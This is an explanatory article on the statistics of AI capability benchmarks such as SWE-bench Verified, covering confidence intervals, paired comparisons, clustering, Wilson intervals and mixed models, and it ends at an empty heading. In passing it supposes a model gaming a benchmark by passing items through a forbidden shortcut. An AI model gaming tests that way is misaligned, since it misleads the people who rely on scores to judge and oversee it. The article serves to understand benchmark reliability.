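# Statistical rigour and gaming in AI capability benchmarks

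## What a benchmark score is and how it is used

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks, called items, can be exam questions, programming problems, photographs to label or jobs to carry out on a computer. A model attempts every item, a scorer decides which attempts succeeded, and the average over all the items is the model's score. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by such scores. Most people who use AI also judge it informally by trying a few prompts of their own, without fixed items or a scoring rule.

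Calculating a benchmark score is no harder than marking a school exam. Deciding what can be concluded from the score is harder, and depends largely on details that a single percentage doesn't show. Following one test item from start to finish shows where those details arise.

### One item, from issue to mark

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built it from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. A user who finds a fault reports it in an "issue", and whoever repairs it proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", often with new tests to show that the repair works. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, touched the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024) released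 a smaller set of 500 after 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the originals for vague issues and unfair tests.

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The crash happens because the code looks up a variable, `kern`, before it has a value. The issue contains the lines that trigger the crash, the error message and little else. The model gets this text and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines and the human repairs average 33, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

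A language model by itself only produces text. To open files, run programs and change code, it needs a harness, which is the software that gives the model its prompt and tools during a test and sets the time limits and number of attempts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the harness this research group uses for its own tests of new models. The prompt contains the issue, a list of tools and an instruction to leave the tests alone. The model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and the harness returns the result with a reminder of how many tokens (words or pieces of words) remain. The limit is 2 million tokens of fresh text, with a larger allowance for text that the system has already stored. A model that exceeds the limit must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI also cuts the network connection and deletes the project's later history, because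 it contains the human solution.

On the SymPy item, a competent model would presumably search for `kernS`, run the reporter's code to see the crash, make sure that `kern` has a value before it is used, and run the code again. A scoring program then applies the model's changes and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the model has seen. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. For this item, it includes a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right formula. The second group passed both before and after the human repair, and catches repairs that break something else. The median item in the original SWE-bench has 51 tests in this second group. An item counts as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct repair scores the same as no repair.

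### From 500 marks to a place on a leaderboard

The score is the sum of the marks divided by their number:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₀) / 500, where each x is 1 or 0.

A model that resolves 400 of the 500 issues scores 80%. Each issue counts for a fifth of a percentage point, however hard it is. OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of the issues would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour, so a model could fail all 45 and still score 91%.

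The same model can also get quite different scores under similar benchmark names. OpenAI and Epoch AI give figures for three cases where something other than the model changed.

| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Harness, on a 300-item subset (SWE-bench Lite) | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | Items: the 500 of Verified in place of the original set | 16% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Items: 16 of the 500 left out for technical reasons | 59.9% | 59.8% |

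The tenfold difference for GPT-4 came from the harness. An early harness fetched some relevant files for the model, and a later one let it work as an agent. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. GPT-4o's score doubled partly because Verified has easier items on average and partly because OpenAI had removed many that no model could fairly solve. Leaving out 16 items makes little difference in practice, though it could shift a score by as much as 3.2 points. Developers have reported results on 477, 489 and 500 items.

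The official leaderboard deals with the harness problem by keeping two lists. One accepts any system. The other, "Bash Only", runs every model in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line. Even so, SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable.

### Who or what does the marking

Running a program's tests is one of four common ways to score an answer. The oldest is to use an answer key. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, uses one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included GPQA-Diamond in a 2026 analysis of 22 leading models. Scoring with a key is inexpensive, and the same answer always gets the same score, but the method suits only questions with short, settled answers.

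A benchmark can use another model to grade long answers. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors wrote criteria for a good reply to each health question, and a language model checks every reply against them. This makes it possible to grade thousands of free-form answers, but the grading model's mistakes carry over into the scores.

The last method needs no correct answer. On the site long known as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. Because visitors supply the prompts, the site has no fixed items and is a benchmark only in a loose sense. Its rankings still play the same public role as benchmark scores.

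### What people do with scores

AI companies put benchmark scores in their launch announcements. The programmer Simon Willison calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that labs "love to list". In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), he welcomed a new run by the benchmark's own team because the results did not come from the labs themselves. Buyers also read scores, and NIST names procurers among the people who need to understand them.

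Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. The practice has spread well beyond computer science. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models of protein structure that had far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a benchmark contest that began in 1994.

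Scores also inform forecasts and safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures to track and forecast how far its models could act on their own, and so whether they had reached the "medium" level of risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In a risk assessment, the worry is that a score is too low, rather than inflated as is usually feared, because a low score can let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. OpenAI said it built SWE-bench Verified because the original items made models look weaker than they were.

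### From 100 spoken sentences to software agents

Early AI research had no agreed way to measure progress. Its main funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programme managers there judged the work by researchers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to an official history of the agency cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed a contest instead, in which every team would run its system on the same unseen data and the team with the highest accuracy would win the grant.

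The first contest, in speech recognition, took place in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) specified 100 recorded sentences for each type of system. The original plan called for 1,200, but computers were slow. With live speakers, the systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, the same all-or-nothing rule that SWE-bench applies to a repair. BBN's model won narrowly, which Koch and Peterson acknowledge might have been a fluke, but it won decisively the next year against a larger field.

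Two of the later problems with benchmarks were already present. Pallett forbade teams to tune their systems on the test sentences, but he expected the rules' many exceptions to limit any future use of the material. Some of the grammars the systems relied on had also already been fitted to a pool of sentences that included the test sentences.

Accounts of the contest disagree about whether it helped cause the "AI winter", the long slump in funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents the poor showing of conventional AI in 1987 as one cause. Koch and Peterson, and *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, put the slump first and treat the contest as DARPA's response to it. This second account fits the dates better, since Sears made his proposal when money was already short.

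The next landmark was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), shows that the 15.3% came from entries with extra training data, and that the team's error using only the contest's data was 16.4%. The lead was about ten percentage points either way. Research on neural networks grew rapidly from the following year, while work on rival methods stalled.

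Today's best-known benchmarks test language models and the agents that companies build from them, and they become outdated quickly. The best model in the first SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues in 2023. By July 2025, SWE-bench's own team reported 65% on the cleaner 500-item set, using a harness of about 100 lines of code. Epoch AI now labels that set "Flawed". SWE-bench has many successors, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions with other programming languages, with screenshots and with much longer tasks. This turnover is partly due to saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models.

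### Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats the law as a caution against putting a statistical measurement under competitive pressure.

The speech contests show how this works without bad faith. According to the computer scientist Kenneth Church, whom *Datasets* quotes, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They used each result to decide which changes to keep. Some changes made the system better at understanding speech, and others only made it better at the sentences in the test, but both kinds raised the score. The harder people try to raise the score, the more changes of the second kind they are likely to keep. Gaming means raising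 a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. A developer can do this, and a model can too, by passing an item in a forbidden way.

The pressure to raise scores can distort a whole field as well as a single score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses Koch and Peterson's complaint that when publication depends on a record score, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly, and other approaches are neglected. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, argues that in late 2026 raising scores is expensive but well understood, and the hard part is knowing which scores are worth raising.

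Goodhart's law is a reason to check benchmark scores, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, yet machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on it for decades. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", meaning both that they were a mistake and that they made the field. Only evidence can show how far a particular score has drifted from the ability it is meant to measure.

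### Four questions about any score

Suppose that a company announces a model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified. There are four separate things to ask about that number:

1. Is it precise? With another 500 issues of the same kind, or a second run on these, how far might it move?
2. Was it honestly obtained?
3. Does it measure the ability it is named after?
4. Does it predict how useful the model will be?

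Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that different conclusions need different assumptions. Even generalising from the test items to similar items normally requires three: the test data did not influence the model, the items were drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them. SWE-bench fits the second assumption poorly because its items come from 12 popular projects and were selected through a series of filters.

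Repeated runs and a large number of items can largely settle how precise a benchmark score is, but they don't make it more honest. A model that had memorised the human repairs would score near 100% on 500 items or on 5,000, with a tiny margin of error. Researchers need experiments on what a model has already seen to detect contamination, meaning the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. Detecting gaming requires records of what the developer submitted and what the model did during the test.

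A benchmark score can be precise and free of gaming and still be described as measuring more than it does. Fixing bugs in Python libraries, with tests available to confirm each fix, is only part of software engineering. Finding out whether performance on that part reflects ability in the rest requires inspecting the test items and comparing results across different tests. Showing that a model is useful requires evidence from outside the benchmark about how using it affects the speed and quality of real work. A firm whose code is twenty years old and in another language might learn very little from the 80% score, even if the score is legitimate.

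## How much a score on a limited number of questions can show

Suppose a rival of the company with the 80% score reports that its own model resolved 396 of the same 500 issues, or 79.2%. The company's model resolved 400, so it leads by 0.8 percentage points, or four issues. To judge whether that lead reflects a difference in ability, a buyer needs to know how much both scores would change on 500 other issues of the same kind. Opinion pollsters face the same problem when they survey a thousand people to estimate a country's opinion, and the same arithmetic applies.

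Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this arithmetic for language models. Miller treated the items as a random sample from a much larger, unobserved population of all the items that might equally well have ended up in the benchmark. The score is then an estimate of the model's average over that whole population.

### The standard error

Call that average p. On an item picked at random, the model gets a mark of 1 with probability p and a mark of 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of the mark, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

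p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

If the items are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of N marks has variance N × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N to get the score divides the variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

Since p is unknown, the usual practice is to put the measured score in its place. For the model with 79.2%:

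√(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.0182, or about 1.8 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve, in which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin is therefore 1.96 × 1.815 = 3.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 75.6% to 82.8%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew 500 fresh items and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain p.

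The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. At this level of accuracy, 100 questions give a margin of about ±8 points, 2,000 give ±1.8 and 10,000 give ±0.8.

### Comparing two models

The other model's score of 80.0% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 points. If the two models had taken different tests, each with its own random 500 items, the variances of the scores would add up:

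√(1.815² + 1.789²) = 2.55 points, and 1.96 × 2.55 = 5.0 points.

The lead would then be 0.8 ± 5.0 points, which is compatible with the second model being anything from 4.2 points worse to 5.8 points better.

Published charts can hide how uncertain a score is. Many show a bar of one standard error on either side of each score, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that viewers treat these bars as almost certain to contain the true value, and that labs often don't label them. Google DeepMind has reported accuracy plus or minus one standard error, and Anthropic has published bars without a confidence level, while the evaluation group METR shows 95% intervals. The choice matters when people judge a difference by whether two bars overlap. If two independent scores have equal standard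 errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% bars just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. Overlap is a poor test with either kind of bar, and it's better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

That interval can also be much narrower than ±5 points, because both models attempted the same items. An issue that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by comparing the models item by item. Suppose that they disagree on 10% of the items:

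| | 80.0% model right | 80.0% model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% model right | 373 | 23 |
| 79.2% model wrong | 27 | 77 |

Only the 50 disagreements carry any information about which model is better. Subtracting one model's marks from the other's gives +1 on 27 items, −1 on 23 items and 0 on the remaining 450. The average difference is 4/500 = 0.008, and the average squared difference is 50/500 = 0.1. The variance is the second figure minus the square of the first:

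0.1 − 0.008² = 0.0999

√(0.0999 / 500) = 0.0141, and 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.8 points.

The lead is now 0.8 ± 2.8 points. Pairing has almost halved the margin of error without requiring more data, but zero is still well inside the interval. If a fair coin toss decided each of the 50 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 23 would occur about two times in three.

Miller uses invented scores for two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", to show how pairing can overturn a first impression. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two of three benchmarks, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, a mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from chance. The mathematics test has 5,000 items, and the paired interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. The intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, partly because one of those tests has only 164 items.

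### How many items a small difference needs

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equally good. The test may simply have been too small to reveal a difference. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and a common target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. To meet that target, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The 1.96 guards against false alarms, and the 0.84 is the distance on a bell curve that leaves 80% of results on one side. Rearranging gives the number of items:

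N = 2.80² × variance / difference² = 7.85 × 0.0999 / 0.008² ≈ 12,000.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, which gives it about a 9% chance of detecting a true 0.8-point lead. Detecting that lead reliably would take about 12,000 items, 24 times as many. The smallest difference that a 500-item benchmark can detect 80% of the time is about 4 points. Miller works through a similar case with a 3-point difference and slightly more variance, and finds that it requires 969 items. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

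Even 12,000 items may be too few, because 10% is a low rate of disagreement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Wang found that when models of similar ability attempt each item once, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. In the example, that would be 1.8 points. The models would then disagree on about 16% of the items, the margin would be ±3.6 points, and detecting the lead would take roughly 20,000 items.

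Two runs of the same model can give different results on more than 10% of tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web applications, one model changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) across two runs with the same settings, and another changed on 12.7%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they make it hard to believe that two different models would disagree on only 10% of items after one attempt each.

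A small sample usually shows little, but a single success is strong evidence if the chance of succeeding by luck was close to zero beforehand. Wang notes that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. Most benchmark items are nothing like that. Once models start to pass some of a benchmark's items, comparing their scores requires the usual sample sizes, however hard the items are.

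### Items that come in groups

These calculations all assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Those dozen questions therefore provide less information than a dozen independent ones would. If a model always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, each passage counts as a single item.

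The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) × the sum of (mark − score) × (other mark − score) over all such pairs, with each pair counted in both orders.

When related items tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Without that tendency, the products cancel out. The size of the correction is hard to guess without the data. Miller calculated the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

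The 500 issues in the running example come from 12 projects, so they are grouped too. If the projects were of equal size and the marks within each had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 40.7 × 0.05 = 3.0 times as large, where 40.7 is the number of other issues in the same project. The margin on the 79.2% score would grow from ±3.6 to ±6.2 points. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but it shows that even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. The number of projects can matter more than the number of issues when estimating how the model would do on other projects.

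Repeated trials under the same conditions also form groups. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in strategic games, found that accounting for this grouping widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

### Repeated runs of the same items

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score changes from run to run even when the questions stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A developer could easily see a 2-point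 "improvement" between two runs of an unchanged model.

Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, was set to zero. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers group requests produce small differences that can grow. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model's reasoning about an issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites, was identical for 93 tokens. The runs diverged at the 94th, and one went on to search a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

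Running each item several times and averaging the marks reduces this part of the noise. With K runs per item, the variance of a score is

(variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / N.

Running a model more times on each item reduces only the variance within items. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Two runs per item instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between items remains.

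Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between items cancels out. Wang found that random variation between runs usually accounts for most of the remaining variance. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it typically made up more than four fifths of the variance of a paired difference. If the same were true of the two models in the running example, ten runs per item would reduce the number of items needed to detect the 0.8-point lead from about 12,000 to about 3,400. Each model would need 34,000 attempts instead of 12,000, but paying for more attempts is often easier than finding thousands of new items.

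It is a mistake to treat ten answers to each of 500 items as 5,000 independent results, because this makes the confidence interval far too narrow. It is also a mistake to lower the temperature just to make scores steadier, because this changes the model under test and can turn an item it would pass 60% of the time into one it always passes. In an example from Miller, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between items, which repeated runs can't reduce.

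An average score also doesn't show how dependable a model is. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a model resolved 34.4% of the issues on a typical run, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% might matter most to a programmer who can check each repair and try again, and the 15.5% to one who wants to leave the system unattended.

The open models in that study scored between 16% and 64%, well below today's leaders. Newer models vary between runs by different amounts. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on 32 web applications, includes three runs each of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models, graded from 0 to 1. Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, far more than the 0.001 difference between their grades. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread,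 but it would be unsafe to assume that newer models are steadier. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

### Where the bell curve fails

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples, so it can give absurd results with few items. If a model gets 8 out of 10 items right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126, the margin is 1.96 × 0.126 = 0.248, and the interval runs from 55% to 105%. The result is worse with 10 out of 10, because the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty.

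The trouble comes from using the measured score in place of p when calculating the standard error. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson published a way round this. Wilson's method takes every possible value of p in turn, calculates the standard error that this p would produce, and keeps the value if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 8 out of 10, take p = 0.49. Its standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 10) = 0.158, and the score of 0.8 lies 0.31 away, which is 1.96 standard errors, so 49% is the lower end of the interval. The full formula, where s is the measured score and z is 1.96, is

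[s + z²/(2N) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

Wilson's method gives a range of 49% to 94% for a score of 8 out of 10, and 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10. For 396 out of 500 it gives 75.4% to 82.5%, almost the same as the simple formula, so it can be used for large samples as well as small ones.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested how often each method's intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 tests in all. With few items, intervals based on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title) missed the true accuracy much more often than they should. So did those from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing marks and looks at how the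 average varies. If a model passed every item, the new samples contain no failures, so at 10 out of 10 the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Wilson's intervals contained the true accuracy at close to the promised rate. The Clopper-Pearson method, which guarantees at least that rate, gave wider intervals than necessary.

Bayesian intervals also did well. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start, then after 8 right answers out of 10 there is a 95% probability that p lies between 48% and 94%. The analysis also gives probabilities that a confidence interval can't, such as the probability that the model's true accuracy exceeds 50%, which is about 97% here.

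For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or this Bayesian one. For grouped items and comparisons between two models, they recommend Bayesian methods that model the grouping or pairing directly. In their simulations with groups of five related questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. The main experiments favoured their Bayesian methods, because the prior matched the way the simulation drew the true accuracies. When they repeated the experiments with priors that didn't match, the Bayesian intervals for a single score became too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly as the number of items grew.

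Later work agrees about the simple case. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals meant to have 95% coverage contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 right-or-wrong items, while Wilson intervals did so 96% of the time. With samples from real evaluation data, the figures were 86% and 96%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the two methods researchers use most, the usual bell-curve formula and the basic bootstrap, performed worst. Bowyer and colleagues consider the bell-curve formula unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. It is reliable for a single score of about 80% on 500 independent items, but many benchmarks report separate scores for categories with only a few dozen items each.

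Even an accurate interval is very wide when there are only 10 items. If a model answers 8 correctly, the interval can rule out that it fails almost every time, but not that it fails half the time.

### This benchmark, or all benchmarks like it

The interval of 75.6% to 82.8% estimates how well the model would do on the whole population of similar issues. A reader might only want to know how well it does on these 500. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, calls the model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy", and its expected score on the whole population from which those items are drawn "generalized accuracy".

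The best estimate of both may be 79.2%, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary between runs. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If the model in the running example varied as much, one run would give its benchmark accuracy to within about 2.2 points, and ten runs to within about 0.7. About 30 runs of each model on the same 500 issues would be enough to detect a true 0.8-point lead in benchmark accuracy 80% of the time. However, more runs on those issues could not show whether the lead would hold on another 500.

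NIST found this pattern in real results for 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula, √(p(1 − p)/N), was valid for generalized accuracy but gave much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the random variation in which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

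Experts don't fully agree about which quantity to report. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator and asks only that it be explicit. Wang argues that an interval for a fixed set of questions makes sense only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. He criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for giving intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. Wang's argument is stronger when scores guide choices about real work, because hardly any buyer wants a model just to solve those 500 old issues. Confusing the two quantities can cause large errors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) compared ways of calculating 95% intervals in simulations based on tests of agents that operate a computer. Intervals that allowed only for variation between runs contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Allowing for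 variation in the computer environment as well raised this to 56%, and the intervals reached 95% only when they also allowed for the choice of tasks.

NIST's report also proposes a more efficient way to estimate generalized accuracy, called a generalized linear mixed model. In its most common form, such a model gives every AI system an ability and every item a difficulty, and fits them all together:

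log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the system − difficulty of the item.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance for one of difficulty 2. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates its width from all the systems' results, and calculates each system's expected score over the whole curve. Results from 22 models provide much more information about item difficulty than results from one, which is why the method can give narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but its intervals were narrower than those from both the simple formula and a method based on averages over repeated runs.

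The fitted difficulties are informative in themselves. Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, while the difficulty labels supplied by the question writers had only a weak relationship with how hard the models found the questions. The method also separates variation between items from variation between runs. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin problems the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore write more penguin problems, but might do better to repeat the logic problems.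 (The third benchmark, Global-MMLU Lite, allowed a similar comparison between languages.)

### Borrowing information when data are scarce

A single attempt at a long task can cost hundreds of dollars, so some evaluations have fewer than 20 results in a category. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes methods and software that the UK AI Security Institute developed for such small samples. The methods combine a mixed model like NIST's with Bayesian priors, and group attempts within items, items within subjects, and subjects within broader domains.

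The main benefit is partial pooling, in which an estimate for one category borrows information from the others. Suppose that a model averages 70% over many subjects and gets 9 out of 10 in biology. Taking the 90% at face value ignores how lucky a run of ten can be, and replacing it with 70% ignores the biology results altogether. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

weight on biology's own score = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + sampling variance).

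If true scores differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between subjects is 0.1² = 0.01. The sampling variance for ten questions is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021. The weight on the biology score is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.021) = 0.32, and the estimate for biology is 70% + 0.32 × (90% − 70%) = 76%. With 90 right out of 100, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate 87%. HiBayES applies the same principle, but it uses log-odds and estimates the variance between subjects from the data.

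The team applied the method to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task by each of several models at different levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1, so the ten attempts added much less information than ten separate tasks would have. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted the data better than one that didn't. From that fit, the team also found that more reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

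Mixed models and partial pooling both gain precision by making extra assumptions. A mixed model assumes a shape for the distribution of question difficulties, usually a bell curve, and assumes that a single ability score captures most of the variation in how a system performs. That score describes a system badly if it is unusually good at chemistry and weak at physics. Partial pooling assumes that the categories are similar enough for results in one to help predict results in another. The analyst can check some of these assumptions against the data, but the checks are weakest when data are scarce, which is also when the assumptions most affect the results.

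An example in HiBayES shows how much can depend on the prior. It combines 1,257 coding items, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47%, with 6,768 reasoning items, on which it scored 84%. The prior treated the scores in the two domains as likely to be within a few points of each other. Thousands of items easily outweighed that prior, but ten items in each domain would not have, and the analysis would have pulled the two estimates close together despite a real gap of 37 points.

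Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky when there are few questions. A model that answers 8 of 10 questions correctly has an interval of roughly 48% to 94%, which contains the whole interval of a model that answers 400 of 500 correctly. The two would count as equivalent even though the first model's true accuracy might well be 60%. It is safer to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then check whether the interval for the difference lies within that limit.

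### What no interval covers

All the methods so far account for chance in which items are chosen and how the model answers them. Their intervals leave out the winner's curse, which is the tendency for the top score in a long list to be partly luck. They usually also leave out the effects of rewording a prompt or changing the grading model. Analysts can include these effects with more data and a better calculation, but there are other errors that adding items does not reduce.

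A confidence interval does not account for errors in the answer key. Suppose a model resolves 396 of 500 issues, a score of 79.2% with a 95% interval of 75.6% to 82.8%. If 25 of the issues have faulty tests that reject every correct repair, the model has resolved 396 of the 475 sound issues, or 83.4%, which is outside that interval. With 50,000 issues and the same share of faulty ones, the interval would shrink to ±0.4 points around the same wrong score of 79.2%.

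Gaming has a similar effect in the other direction. A model that uses a forbidden shortcut to pass 20 issues gains 4 points, five times the lead in the running example. The standard error formula does not distinguish those 20 passes from legitimate ones, and if the shortcut works every time, repeated runs will make the inflated score look more reliable.

More questions of one kind also cannot show how well a model does at another kind of task. Thousands more bug reports from popular Python libraries would narrow the confidence interval around a score called "software engineering", but they would provide no evidence about whether the model can design a new system or work out what a customer wants.

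## Re-analyses of published leaderboards

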